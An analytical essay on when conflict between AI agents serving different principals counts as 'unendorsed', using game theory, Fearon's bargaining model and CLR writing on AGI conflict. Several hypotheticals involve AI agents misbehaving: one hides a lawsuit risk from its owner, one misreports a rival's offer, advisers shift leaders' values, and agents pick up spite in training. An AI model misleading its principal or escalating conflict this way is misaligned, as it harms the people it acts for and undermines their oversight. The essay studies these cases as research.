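# Unendorsed and Chosen Conflict Between the Principals of AI Systems

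## Principals, AI agents and the puzzle of costly conflict

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its principal. When agents with different principals deal with each other, they can end up in a conflict that leaves all of those principals worse off than a settlement would have. Sometimes a principal wanted the conflict, but in other cases none of the principals would have approved, on reflection, of the decisions that led to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) calls the second kind unendorsed conflict. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) The distinction matters because better-designed agents might prevent unendorsed conflict but do little about a principal who wants to fight.

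In a simple example, two firms claim the same patent, whose licence income is worth 100 units. Each firm hands the dispute to an AI agent and tells it to get the best terms it can. Each agent expects the other to back down before going to court, and demands 60 under threat of suing. Neither backs down. Each firm then pays 20 in legal costs for an even chance of winning the whole patent. Both agents followed their instructions, though both firms would gladly have split the income equally.

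*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a real but harmless episode that is somewhat similar. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Nobody went to court over it, but it is hard to believe that either seller wanted that price.

### What following orders amounts to

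The loyalty of the two patent agents is usually called intent alignment. The definition comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The post says only "alignment"; Christiano offered "intent alignment" as the more specific term in an interview with Filan (2021).

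The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. Similarly, an agent can be fully intent-aligned and still misjudge how stubborn its opponent is, as both patent agents did. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, and thinks "what H wants" is even harder to define than "trying".

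The definition also relates one agent to one operator, so it does not cover how two well-aligned agents with different operators will interact. Hammond and colleagues argue that risks from many interacting agents need separate study, partly because aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

In game theory, an outcome is Pareto-inferior when another available outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none. The lawsuit is Pareto-inferior to the even split. Hammond and colleagues call any such outcome among parties whose interests partly clash "conflict", including wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) uses a slightly stricter test for costly conflict, requiring that all the parties prefer some other outcome to the one they got.

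A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the example of two enemies who each choose between limited and total war. Mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each, and mutual total war is worth 0.1. A side that wages total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and leaves the enemy with 0. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual total war are both equilibria, even though mutual restraint is worth four times as much to each side.

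### The puzzle

The numbers in the patent dispute come from *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). In his example, two people, or two states, are dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives both sides more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting.

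In the general case, the prize is worth 1, side A wins a fight with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> for A and *c*<sub>B</sub> for B. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so such a settlement exists whenever fighting costs something. In the patent case, the range runs from 30 to 70, and its width of 40 is what the two firms would otherwise spend on lawyers.

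Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be a true probability of winning, and both sides must recognise that it exists, even if they estimate it differently. The sides must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the prize must be divisible.

War between rational parties is therefore puzzling even when each expects to gain more than it loses, which is how people often explain why states fight. Each firm above expects to get 30 from its lawsuit rather than nothing, but suing is still foolish when 50 is on offer. An explanation has to show what keeps the parties from finding or keeping a bargain that both prefer.

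### Why rational parties fight anyway

Fearon defends two main answers, private information and the inability to commit. Clifton takes over both and adds miscoordination.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Suppose firm A's agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether a lawsuit would cost firm B 20 or only 5. If B's costs are 20, it expects 30 from a lawsuit and will concede up to 70. If they are 5, it expects 45 and will concede only 55. The agent thinks the higher costs are three times as likely as the lower. Demanding 55 gets A 55 for certain, while demanding 70 gives it a three in four chance of 70 and a one in four chance of a lawsuit worth 30, for an average of 60. The agent therefore demands 70 and accepts the risk of a lawsuit. If a lawsuit happens, A can expect 30 from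 it and B 45, though both would have done better with an even split.

If firm B has low costs, it cannot credibly say so, because a firm B with high costs would make the same claim to be offered 45 instead of 30. Explaining the fight therefore requires both ignorance and a reason to hide or distort the truth. Fearon finds both in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to persuade Russia to compromise, because Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

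Conflict can also arise when both sides know everything but cannot commit to an agreement. Two states, unlike two firms, have no court that will reliably hold them to a settlement. Suppose they dispute the same prize of 100, and whichever attacks an unprepared neighbour wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth 75 less the 20 lost by fighting, or 55. Each state would therefore gain by breaking an agreement to split the prize evenly, and no other division gives both of them 55. If both attack at once, the odds are even again and each can expect only 30, so both would sign a binding promise not to attack if they could. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure.

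Smaller advantages do less harm. If the surprise attacker wins only six times in ten, an attack is worth 40, and the range of splits that both sides would keep to narrows from 30–70 to 40–60. Fearon thinks this narrowing is more realistic than the extreme case. He regards another commitment problem as more common in history: a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

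The two patent agents miscoordinated. Suppose each agent commits in advance to demanding either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share what is left over. If both demand 60, they go to court. The table gives firm A's payoff first.

| | B's agent demands 40 | B's agent demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A's agent demands 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, and in both, one agent asks for 60 and the other for 40. The lawsuit is not an equilibrium, because either agent would have asked for 40 if it had known the other would ask for 60. But neither agent knows what the other will ask for. An agent does best to ask for 60 if it thinks the other will probably ask for 40, and both agents can think this at once. Clifton calls the result incompatible commitments and treats it as the central example of catastrophic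 miscoordination.

It is also the cause that better technology seems least likely to remove. AI agents might one day let each other inspect copies of themselves, which would help with hidden information and with broken promises. They would still sometimes have to commit before knowing what the other side had committed to, and Clifton notes that a greater power to commit could make such clashes more frequent. (Hammond and colleagues keep the word "miscoordination" for agents that share a single goal, and would file the patent dispute under conflict.)

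Clifton argues, informally, that apart from a few implausible cases, these causes cover every way in which rational agents can reach an outcome when they would all prefer a different one. "Rational" here means that an agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs. Real AI agents may fall short of that and fight because of simple mistakes. The list also doesn't cover agents that lose little or nothing by fighting, such as spiteful ones.

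### Indivisible prizes and failures to coordinate

The two accounts differ in two places, one of which is miscoordination. Fearon considers only a mild form of it, in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. He argues that talking should easily settle this, and that it would be far-fetched for two states to fail at it. Clifton points out that this argument assumes parties will find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what is best given its beliefs, which can be wrong about the other agent's plans.

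Clifton's weaker assumption seems better for bargaining. In Fearon's mild case, both sides want the same equilibrium, so neither has a reason to lie about its plans. In the table above, the two equilibria favour different firms, and talk does not help much if each agent says it will ask for 60.

The other difference concerns prizes that cannot be shared, such as a throne. If one claimant must get 100 and the other nothing, no award leaves both better off than fighting, because the one who gets nothing would prefer the 30 from a fight. Fearon accepts this as a third logically possible explanation for war but does not find it compelling. Parties can usually compensate the loser, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. He reports that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

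A fair lottery over the throne would be worth 50 to each claimant. But after the draw, the loser can either concede and get nothing or fight and expect 30. Unless something binds the loser to the result, the lottery only replaces the problem of an indivisible prize with a commitment problem. Clifton makes this point with the example of two countries and a holy site.

Clifton concludes that where no payment can compensate the loser, a fight over an indivisible prize is not inefficient, and so is not a case of costly conflict. Yet Clifton's own appendix lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a cause of inefficient outcomes. The two claims could both hold, depending on whether a lottery that nobody is able to hold counts as an available outcome. Even so, the conclusion has a problem. After the fight the winner has 80 and the loser is down 20. If the loser had simply handed over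 the throne, they would have had 100 and nothing, which is better for both. That kind of waste is what makes war a puzzle for Fearon, and it does not depend on the prize being divisible.

### Who chose the fight

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that takes the decisions and bears the costs. He sets aside leaders who start wars whose costs fall on other people, though he believes such cases matter a great deal in practice. Delegation to AI agents creates a similar split between the one who decides and the one who bears the costs, since the agent makes the demand and the principal pays for any lawsuit that results.

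The agent that demanded 70 ran a one-in-four risk of going to court. The owner of firm A may have looked at those odds and told the agent to go ahead. Or the agent may have gone ahead on its own because 60 is more than 55, without ever mentioning the possible lawsuit. In both cases the cause is private information and the payoffs are identical. Similarly, when the two agents each held out for 60, one owner may have preferred suing to accepting less, or neither owner may have known that the agents had made any commitment.

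Historians have long sorted wars into wanted and unwanted ones. Fearon objects that this misunderstands the puzzle, because a war that both sides entered willingly was still wasteful, and we still have to explain why they did not settle. His objection is fair as a point about causes, but when AI agents do the bargaining, their two principals can know why there was no settlement without knowing whether they had chosen the fight.

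## How unendorsed conflict has been defined

The term "unendorsed conflict" comes from a three-post series by Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They define it twice, in the introduction and in the third post. The two definitions usually cover the same conflicts, but they can differ on cases where one side attacks another that wants peace.

### The two definitions

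The Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction defines unendorsed conflict as conflict that AGIs cause and that results from "a sequence of decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would ..." after "an appropriate process of reflection".

The third post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), considers a single human principal, H, and H's agent, A. The post defines an unendorsed conflict as one that "would not have been endorsed on reflection by H", based on the view H would have reached "at the time A was deployed".

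One difference between these definitions is who has to withhold approval. Under the introduction's definition, every principal must, so a conflict does not count as unendorsed if even one principal endorses the decisions. Under the third post's definition, only H's approval matters. H could be the principal on either side, so the same war could be unendorsed when H is one principal and endorsed when H is the other. The introduction also refers more loosely to conflict "not endorsed (on reflection) by the AIs' overseers", who seem to be the same people as the principals. With two overseers, this could mean that neither endorses the conflict, or only that at least one does not.

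The definitions also differ in what the principals judge, which is a series of decisions in the introduction and the conflict itself in the third post. For instance, the owner of firm A could endorse her agent's risky demand for 70 as a good bet but not endorse a lawsuit that resulted from it. The third post's definition doesn't specify whether H should judge the lawsuit as a risk or as something that has already happened.

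Finally, only the third post specifies when the principals reflect. In the introduction, it is unclear whether the reflection is by the principals as they were before the agent existed or as they are once the fighting has started.

Neither definition depends on whether the conflict is bad. The authors call bad conflict "costly by our lights", and this is what they mean by "conflict" unless they specify otherwise. An example is a war that destroys resources people could have used to make things they value. A war can be very costly in this sense even if both principals endorse it.

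### Conflicts that the principal approves of at the time

A simpler definition, under which a conflict is unendorsed if the human principal did not endorse it "at the time the agent decided to engage in conflict", was considered but rejected. The term was meant to cover two kinds of case in which the principal might approve at that moment.

A design mistake can make a later conflict rational. Suppose two states each deploy a military agent that no outsider can inspect, and years later they dispute a province. Neither agent can prove how strong it is or commit to keeping a settlement. Each might correctly conclude that attacking is its best remaining option, and its principal might agree if asked at the time. But the principals made a mistake earlier, when they designed the agents. They could have avoided the war by building agents that were able to open themselves to inspection.

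The other is approval from a principal whose values the AI has corrupted. Suppose two heads of state each rely on an AI adviser for years. The advisers are trying to help, but their briefings dwell on the other country's insults, and each leader slowly comes to hate the other. When a dispute arrives, both leaders want a war and say so. The corruption in question is unintentional, so nobody in this example needs to have lied or schemed.

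If the standard were approval at the time, neither war would count as unendorsed. That standard would also make it too easy to answer the paper's main question, which is whether intent alignment is enough to prevent unendorsed conflict. An intent-aligned agent should check with its principal before doing something irreversible. If it always asked first and fought only with permission, it could never cause a conflict that its principal did not approve of at the time. Intent alignment plus asking first would then be enough by definition, regardless of how the principal came to approve.

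Relying on the principals' approval at the time can also wrongly classify a conflict as unendorsed. In some of the authors' scenarios, a catastrophe leaves human overseers unable to stop an intent-aligned AI from acting on a misunderstanding of what they want. If the overseers are dead or out of reach, they can't approve anything, so every conflict their agents enter would count as unendorsed, including one the overseers would have ordered themselves. Both of the authors' definitions depend on what the principals would endorse, so they can still be applied when nobody is there to ask.

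The introduction's definition fits the design mistake well if the "sequence of decisions" includes the decision to build an agent nobody can inspect. The paper doesn't specify whose decisions belong to the sequence. If only the AIs' decisions count, the sequence starts too late, and the definition has much the same problem as asking on the day.

In the case of the corrupted leaders, the introduction's definition depends heavily on what counts as an "appropriate" process of reflection. A leader who is full of hatred when they start reflecting may well still be full of it at the end. The definition classes their conflict as unendorsed, as intended, only if an appropriate process undoes the effects of the briefings or starts from the leaders as they were before them. The third post uses that earlier starting point directly, because its date is the day the leaders deployed their advisers, when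 neither wanted a war.

Deployment day can also be too late a date to use. By then, the uninspectable agent may be the only one a state has ready, with its rival about to deploy a similar one. The state might then deploy the agent even on reflection, and accept the risk of war, because having no agent would be worse. The mistake happened earlier, when the engineers chose the design, so a date before that choice would handle this case better. The date would also have to come before any earlier AI system could change the principal's values, since using deployment day only excludes the influence of the agent being deployed.

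A principal can also change their mind for good reasons. Suppose a leader learns, ten years after deploying an agent, that a neighbouring government is massacring its own citizens, and decides that a war to stop it is justified, a view the leader did not hold on deployment day. Whether the war counts as unendorsed depends on whether the leader's reflection on deployment day is taken to include learning about the massacre. If it is, reflection becomes very demanding; otherwise, the definition treats learning something as a kind of corruption.

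### Four conflicts

The two definitions are easiest to compare on cases where there is no doubt about what the principals would think.

In the unwanted lawsuit, both patent agents commit to demanding 60, which neither owner would have approved. In the grudge, both owners would rather go to court than accept any settlement the other would offer, and would still feel that way after a year of careful thought. In the invasion, a state orders its agent to seize a neighbour's province and would, on reflection, prefer war to anything the neighbour would concede, while the neighbour only wants to be left alone. In the misled owner's lawsuit, the owner of firm A approves of suing because her agent has wrongly reported that firm B refuses to settle. Firm B had offered an even split, which she would have taken.

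| | None of the principals would endorse the decisions (introduction) | H would not have endorsed the conflict at deployment (third post) | H does not approve on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwanted lawsuit** | Unendorsed | Unendorsed for both owners | Unendorsed for both owners |
| **Grudge** | Not unendorsed | Endorsed by both owners | Endorsed by both owners |
| **Invasion** | Not unendorsed | Unendorsed for the neighbour only | Unendorsed for the neighbour only |
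| **Misled owner** | Unendorsed | Unendorsed for both owners | Unendorsed for firm B's owner only |

Every definition classifies the unwanted lawsuit as unendorsed and the grudge as chosen, though the two could look identical from outside. Clifton describes a trait called unforgivingness. Agents with this trait would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything except their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. If the owners are also unforgiving, their agents represent them faithfully and the lawsuit is a grudge. If the agents picked up the trait in training and the owners don't share it, the lawsuit is unendorsed, even if the agents prefer it to any available settlement.

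The two definitions differ on the invasion. Under the introduction's definition, it isn't unendorsed, because the invader endorses the war. Under the third post's definition, it is unendorsed if H is the neighbour but not if H is the invader. That definition covers one principal and isn't extended to several. If a conflict had to be unendorsed for every H, the invasion wouldn't count and the two definitions would agree. If one H were enough, most wars of conquest would be unendorsed.

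The invasion also shows that "endorsing a sequence of decisions" needs interpretation. If each principal judges only its own side's decisions, the neighbour presumably endorses its decision to defend itself, so no war in which somebody defends themselves could be unendorsed, including one that the attacker started by mistake. The misled owner's lawsuit would not be unendorsed either, since firm B's owner has no objection to having offered a fair split and then defended the case. If each principal instead has to like every decision on both sides, even the invasion becomes unendorsed, because the invader would much rather the neighbour had surrendered.

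A better reading is that a principal endorses the sequence if, on reflection, it prefers the whole course of events to every settlement the others would have accepted. The invader endorses the sequence in this sense, but the neighbour doesn't. In the misled owner's lawsuit, neither owner endorses it, because both would have preferred the even split. This reading gives the verdicts in the table and best fits the term's intended purpose.

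The misled owner is an easier case than the corrupted leaders because she is wrong only about the facts. Once she knows about firm B's offer, her own values would lead her to reject the lawsuit, so it makes little difference whether she reflects on deployment day or after the lawsuit. The two definitions would give different results if firm B's owner had wanted to go to court all along and made the offer only for show. The lawsuit would then be unendorsed for the misled owner under the third post's definition, but not under the introduction's, because firm B's owner endorses it.

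### Why human motives are left out

The term was needed to compare technical work on intent alignment with technical work aimed specifically at conflict, such as helping agents verify each other's intentions or keeping spite out of their training. Neither kind of work addresses "problems that are purely about human motivations", such as an overseer instructing an AI system to start a clearly unjustified conflict.

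Without this restriction, the claim that intent alignment is insufficient would be true but uninteresting. An agent that faithfully serves an invader will help with the invasion, so aligning it doesn't prevent the war. The intended claim, which is less obvious, is that agents trying to do what their principals want may still get them into conflicts that the principals would reject.

This purpose favours the introduction's verdict on the invasion. Better bargaining tools in the neighbour's agent would not have stopped an invader that preferred war to every acceptable settlement, though a better defence might have. The third post's verdict is still somewhat useful to the agent's developers, who want to know whether the agent led its principal into a war the principal would have rejected. But a bad outcome for the neighbour is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the agent.

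Technical problems and human motives can overlap. The technical work described in the paper includes methods for learning a person's preferences that correct for biases such as the "fixed-pie error", the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. An owner who makes this error might sincerely tell her agent to concede nothing. The resulting lawsuit can still be unendorsed, because her motive rests on a mistake that she would correct on reflection, and an agent that understood her better might have prevented it. The paper's restriction therefore excludes only motives that survive reflection.

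Some unendorsed conflicts may also need a political solution. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (x-risk means existential risk) starts from the familiar point that AI systems aligned with different people will have conflicting intentions. It argues that the systems will act on those intentions much faster than any existing human process can resolve the conflicts, so the conflicts are likely to spiral out of control. It concludes that only democratic procedures can settle them, because everyone affected has to endorse the process and respect the outcome.

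Even if all of these conflicts come from human motives, some could still fall within the 2022 definitions, because people can want incompatible things without wanting to fight over them. Both patent owners want the licence income, but neither wants the lawsuit. If two agents escalate a dispute faster than their principals can intervene, they could easily cause a conflict that neither principal would endorse. If the essay is right, preventing such a conflict would take more than technical work. So although "unendorsed" is used to pick out conflicts that technical work might prevent, the word alone doesn't show that technical work is the best way to prevent them.

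### Whether obvious cases are enough

The paper admits in a footnote to its introduction that this is "a vague definition", and that there are "thorny issues" about what it means to endorse something after appropriate reflection. According to the paper, the concept is difficult to avoid when separating what technical work can achieve from what depends on the overseers' motives. The paper therefore tries to use examples of behaviour that would be "obviously unendorsed after appropriate reflection", even if the principal endorses it at the time.

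This reply is reasonable because the series maps out ways in which work on conflict could make a difference, and a few clear examples are enough to show that a possibility exists. The unwanted lawsuit is a clear example on any sensible account of reflection.

But the paper also predicts that the real disagreements will be about quantities, such as how likely and how large different conflicts are, and clear examples don't help much with those. Suppose that out of 100 possible conflicts between AI agents, 20 are obviously unendorsed, 30 are obviously chosen, and 50 are hard to classify. The unendorsed share could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. Somebody deciding how much to spend on conflict-specific research would want to narrow that range, which requires some judgment about the 50 unclear cases.

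The cases that motivated the third post's definition also become less clear when considered in detail. Clifton notes that making agents more transparent could be slow and difficult, and that an agent that took the time to do it might fall critically behind its rivals. A state under that kind of pressure might knowingly deploy an uninspectable agent and stand by the decision on reflection, which would make it hard to call the design a mistake. If an AI adviser changes a leader's mind over several years of honest conversation, people could reasonably disagree about whether the adviser corrupted the leader's values or informed them. The leader's own judgment would not settle the question, because a corrupted leader would also claim to have been informed.

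The restriction to obvious cases doesn't help with the invasion. Everyone knows what both principals want and would want on reflection, but the definitions can still classify it differently because they leave open whether one principal's rejection is enough. Always stating for whom a conflict is unendorsed, and as of when, would fix this without a theory of reflection. The invasion would be unendorsed for the neighbour and chosen by the invader. "Unendorsed" on its own could then be kept for conflicts that every principal would reject.

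## Whether an outcome better for every principal was available

The Pareto test is a simple way to check whether every principal would reject a conflict. If an outcome that all of them would have preferred was available, the conflict may be unendorsed. Otherwise, at least one principal would have objected to each alternative, and the conflict looks chosen. For the patent lawsuit, the test uses the average value of 30 to each firm, because a firm that has already won has 80 and no longer wants an even split.

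The test has to use the principals' preferences. Clifton applies it to the AI agents' preferences, to find out when agents would fight at a cost to themselves. An agent's preferences can differ from its principal's. For instance, training might give both patent agents a desire to harm each other that their owners don't share.

When principals care only about what they get, an outcome better for all of them is nearly always available, because a settlement avoids the losses from fighting. Fearon allows one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. A chosen conflict therefore usually requires at least one principal who cares about something besides what they get.

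The test also flags a lot of harmless waste. Two firms that each spend 1 on lawyers' letters before splitting the income do worse than if they had split it immediately, but nobody would call that a serious conflict. Clifton accepts that inefficiency is arguably too broad a standard, because agents could follow a bargaining rule that wastes something when they disagree about fairness and still avoid a catastrophe.

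### Spite

A fight passes the test most clearly when it is driven by spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake.

Suppose each patent owner values an outcome at her own share minus *a* times the other owner's share, so *a* measures her spite. A lawsuit leaves each owner with 30 on average, so it is worth 30 − 30*a* to her. A settlement that gives her *x* gives the other owner 100 − *x*, so it is worth *x* − *a*(100 − *x*) to her. She accepts the settlement if *x* is at least (30 + 70*a*)/(1 + *a*).

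| Spite of both owners (*a*) | Smallest share each accepts | Shares for firm A that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.5 | about 43 | about 43 to 57 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 2 | about 57 | none |

When *a* is greater than 1, each owner insists on more than half, so no split satisfies both. If they would still feel this way on reflection, they have chosen the lawsuit.

Macé and colleagues explain that spite makes a conflict feel less harmful without reducing the harm it does. A lawsuit leaves each owner 20 worse off than an even split would, but a spiteful owner also enjoys the other's loss. At *a* = 0.5, the lawsuit therefore feels like a loss of only 10. Both owners still prefer some splits to a lawsuit, but the range of those splits is only 13 wide instead of 40, so an agent that slightly misjudges its opponent is more likely to end up in court. A lawsuit between these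 two owners could still be unendorsed, even though their spite helped to cause it.

Spite on one side isn't enough to rule out a split that both owners would accept. If firm A's owner has *a* = 3 and firm B's owner has no spite, A's owner accepts 60 or more and B's owner will concede up to 70. The share A's owner insists on stays below 70 unless she cares only about making firm B worse off. In that case she needs the full 70, and B's owner is indifferent between conceding it and going to court. Clifton calls this extreme pure spite and considers it quite unlikely. In general, some split is acceptable to both owners as long as their values of *a* multiply to no more than 1.

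Firm A's owner also gets a better deal by being spiteful. She gets at least 60, when she might otherwise have settled for 50. Macé and colleagues think AI training could select for spite partly because other agents are more likely to give in to an agent they expect to accept large losses in a fight. Removing spite from an AI agent could therefore lead to worse offers for its principal. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the agent is or may have already committed to a demand.

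### Grudges, revenge and holy sites

There is also no settlement that both patent owners would accept if they are unforgiving and each insists on 60. As with spite, both owners must have this preference, because an ordinary opponent would concede 60 to avoid the lawsuit. Such preferences may be more durable than they look. Clifton cites Abreu and Sethi (2003), who showed that unforgiving bargainers can survive in an evolving population if being more rational carries a disadvantage.

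Revenge is a form of spite that depends on what the other side has done. Macé and colleagues distinguish it from punishment meant to deter. An owner who sues a copier to deter others would drop the case if nobody else would hear about it, but a vengeful owner would continue. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), which found evidence that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

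A vengeful owner might have *a* = 2 towards a thief and *a* = 0 towards an honest competitor. If both owners believe that the other stole the invention, no split satisfies them. But if both are mistaken, learning the truth would end their wish to fight.

Conflicts over prizes that nobody can divide are harder to classify. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even here, a lottery with the same odds is always better than fighting, because it settles who gets the prize without the damage. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which the parties to a contract dispute should prefer to a trial if their chances of winning are about the same in both. The difficulty, as before, is holding the loser to the result.

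The argument also applies to principals who like taking risks, a preference Clifton includes among those that make conflict more likely. A lottery would give them the gamble they want without the losses a war causes.

However, Powell's argument assumes that losing a lottery is no worse than losing a war. Suppose two countries each value a holy site at 100 and losing it in battle at 0, but value giving it up without a fight at −50, because their people would see that as a betrayal. A fair lottery is then worth 25 to each country, while a war with the same odds is worth 30, even after subtracting 20 for the harm each suffers from fighting. If no payment could make up for the betrayal, both countries would choose war even if the lottery were enforceable.

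### Leaders who gain while their citizens lose

So far, each principal has been a person or a state with a single set of preferences. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies what happens when a country's leader has more to gain from a war, or less to lose, than the country as a whole. It measures a leader's political bias by dividing the leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what is at risk. A ruler who owns 5 percent of the country's wealth but would receive 15 percent of anything it conquered has a bias of 3. Prestige or power can increase the bias. The bias can also be below 1, for instance if the leader would lose office after a defeat.

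If both leaders have a bias of 1 and their countries can enforce a treaty, a payment from one to the other can always avoid war. With enough bias, there may be no such payment. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have a wealth of 100 each and an even chance of winning a war. The war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser, so each country would have 90 left on average. A leader with a bias above 1.5 would want to attack. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other a bias of 1, the second pays the first 10 and there is no war. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent it.

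Whether this last war passes the Pareto test depends on whose preferences count. No payment would make both leaders prefer peace, but the citizens of both countries would be better off keeping the 100 each they started with. Jackson and Morelli treat the country as the principal and its leader as an agent who bargains on its behalf. An AI agent that bargains for the leader could carry out the leader's wishes perfectly and still start a war that leaves the citizens of both countries worse off.

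Saying that an AI agent acts for a state is therefore too vague, since the leader and the citizens may disagree about the war. Firms have the same problem. Suppose the managers of the two patent firms get credit for any licence income but aren't held responsible for the legal costs. A lawsuit is then worth 50 to each manager, the same as an even split. If each would also enjoy beating the other in court, they will sue, and each firm's shareholders will lose 20.

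### One-sided aggression

An aggressor usually doesn't want a fight. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* (quoted on the site WIST) that a conqueror always loves peace and would gladly enter our country unopposed. The defender has to be willing to fight to stop him.

A principal can therefore endorse a demand but not the fight that follows. Suppose a state orders its agent to demand 60 percent of a disputed province. The neighbour's agent thinks this is a bluff and offers 40. Neither gives way, and they fight a war worth 30 to each side. The aggressor's leaders may stand by the demand, and they are to blame for making it, but both states would have preferred either proposed split to the war.

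The invasion in the previous section was different because the invader preferred war to anything its neighbour would concede. In Fearon's model, an invader that cares only about territory would not have this preference, however strong the invader was. If it would win nine times out of ten, war is worth 70 to the invader and −10 to the neighbour, so both would prefer that the neighbour give up everything without a fight. An invader that still prefers war must want something else from war, such as glory or revenge, or must doubt that its neighbour would keep to a settlement.

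Powell points out that in models like this one, a state that knows exactly what its enemy wants will always prefer to hand it over, no matter how much that is. This doesn't fit the start of the Second World War very well. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and made a series of concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. As his aims became clearer, they became less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

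Powell's broader argument suggests one reason a defender might take this view. A concession can strengthen the aggressor, who can then demand more. Powell gives the example of Czechoslovakia's fate in the 1938 Munich crisis. A promise to stop after one more concession might have been better for both sides than war, but only if the defender could trust the aggressor to keep it. A defender that refuses to rely on such a promise can also be said to choose war over every settlement it could count on.

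### When the test and endorsement disagree

A fight can pass the Pareto test even though the principals would not endorse it. If two patent owners each have *a* = 2 because they are angry, no split will satisfy them today. But if they would disown their spite after thinking it over, the preferences they would stand by favour an even split, so their lawsuit is unendorsed.

An AI agent can also create this situation by misreading its principal. Clifton notes that an AI could mistake the fixed-pie error for spite. An owner who wrongly assumes that every gain for firm B is a loss for her may bargain like an owner who enjoys firm B's losses. An agent that learned from the mistaken owner's behaviour might turn down offers that she would have accepted if she had understood them.

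A principal can also endorse a policy that leads to a conflict worse for both parties than an available settlement. Suppose ten rivals have similar claims to firm A's patents, each worth 100, and all of them hear about its settlements. If firm A accepts even splits, it gets 500 in total. If it insists on 60 and goes to court with anyone who refuses, nine rivals might concede and one might not. Firm A then expects 570, with 540 from the settlements and 30 from the lawsuit. The lawsuit is worse for both parties than an even split. Firm A's owner could know this and still stand by her policy, because a reputation for settling at 50 would cost her more in the other disputes.

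Jackson and Morelli find something similar in how citizens choose their leaders. In the example above, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 from a country with an unbiased leader, so even unbiased citizens have a reason to want a biased leader. But this choice can lead to war if circumstances change afterward. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the winner of a war could take 60 instead of 40. If that happened, a leader with a bias of 3 would want more than the other country is willing to pay, and there would be a war. A leader with a bias of 2 would always keep the peace but would usually get a payment of only 5.

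| Leader's bias | 90 percent chance: winner takes 40 | 10 percent chance: winner takes 60 | Average gain for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Receives 5 | Receives 10 | 5.5 |
| **3** | Receives 10 | War, loses 10 on average | 8 |

The citizens do better on average with the more biased leader, though they know this means a one in ten chance of war. If war comes, it is worse for the citizens of both countries than peace without any payment. The citizens who chose the leader may still think they made the right choice. Whether they endorsed the war by making that choice depends on whether they judge the war before or after it breaks out.

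### What counts as available

The Pareto test also depends on which alternatives count as available. In the original patent dispute, if either agent alone had demanded less, both firms would have been better off than in court.

If one of the two states tempted to attack each other by surprise held back while the other attacked, it would have a one in four chance of winning and would still suffer the damage of fighting, leaving it with only 5 on average. Mutual restraint is physically possible, but it isn't available if we count only agreements that both states would keep.

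Enforcement can affect which payments prevent a war. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a country is willing to pay up to 10 to stop a neighbour with a strongly biased leader from attacking. With an enforceable treaty, a payment of 10 works. Without one, that payment might strengthen the neighbour so much that it attacks anyway, while a payment of 8 might leave the balance of power almost unchanged and prevent the war.

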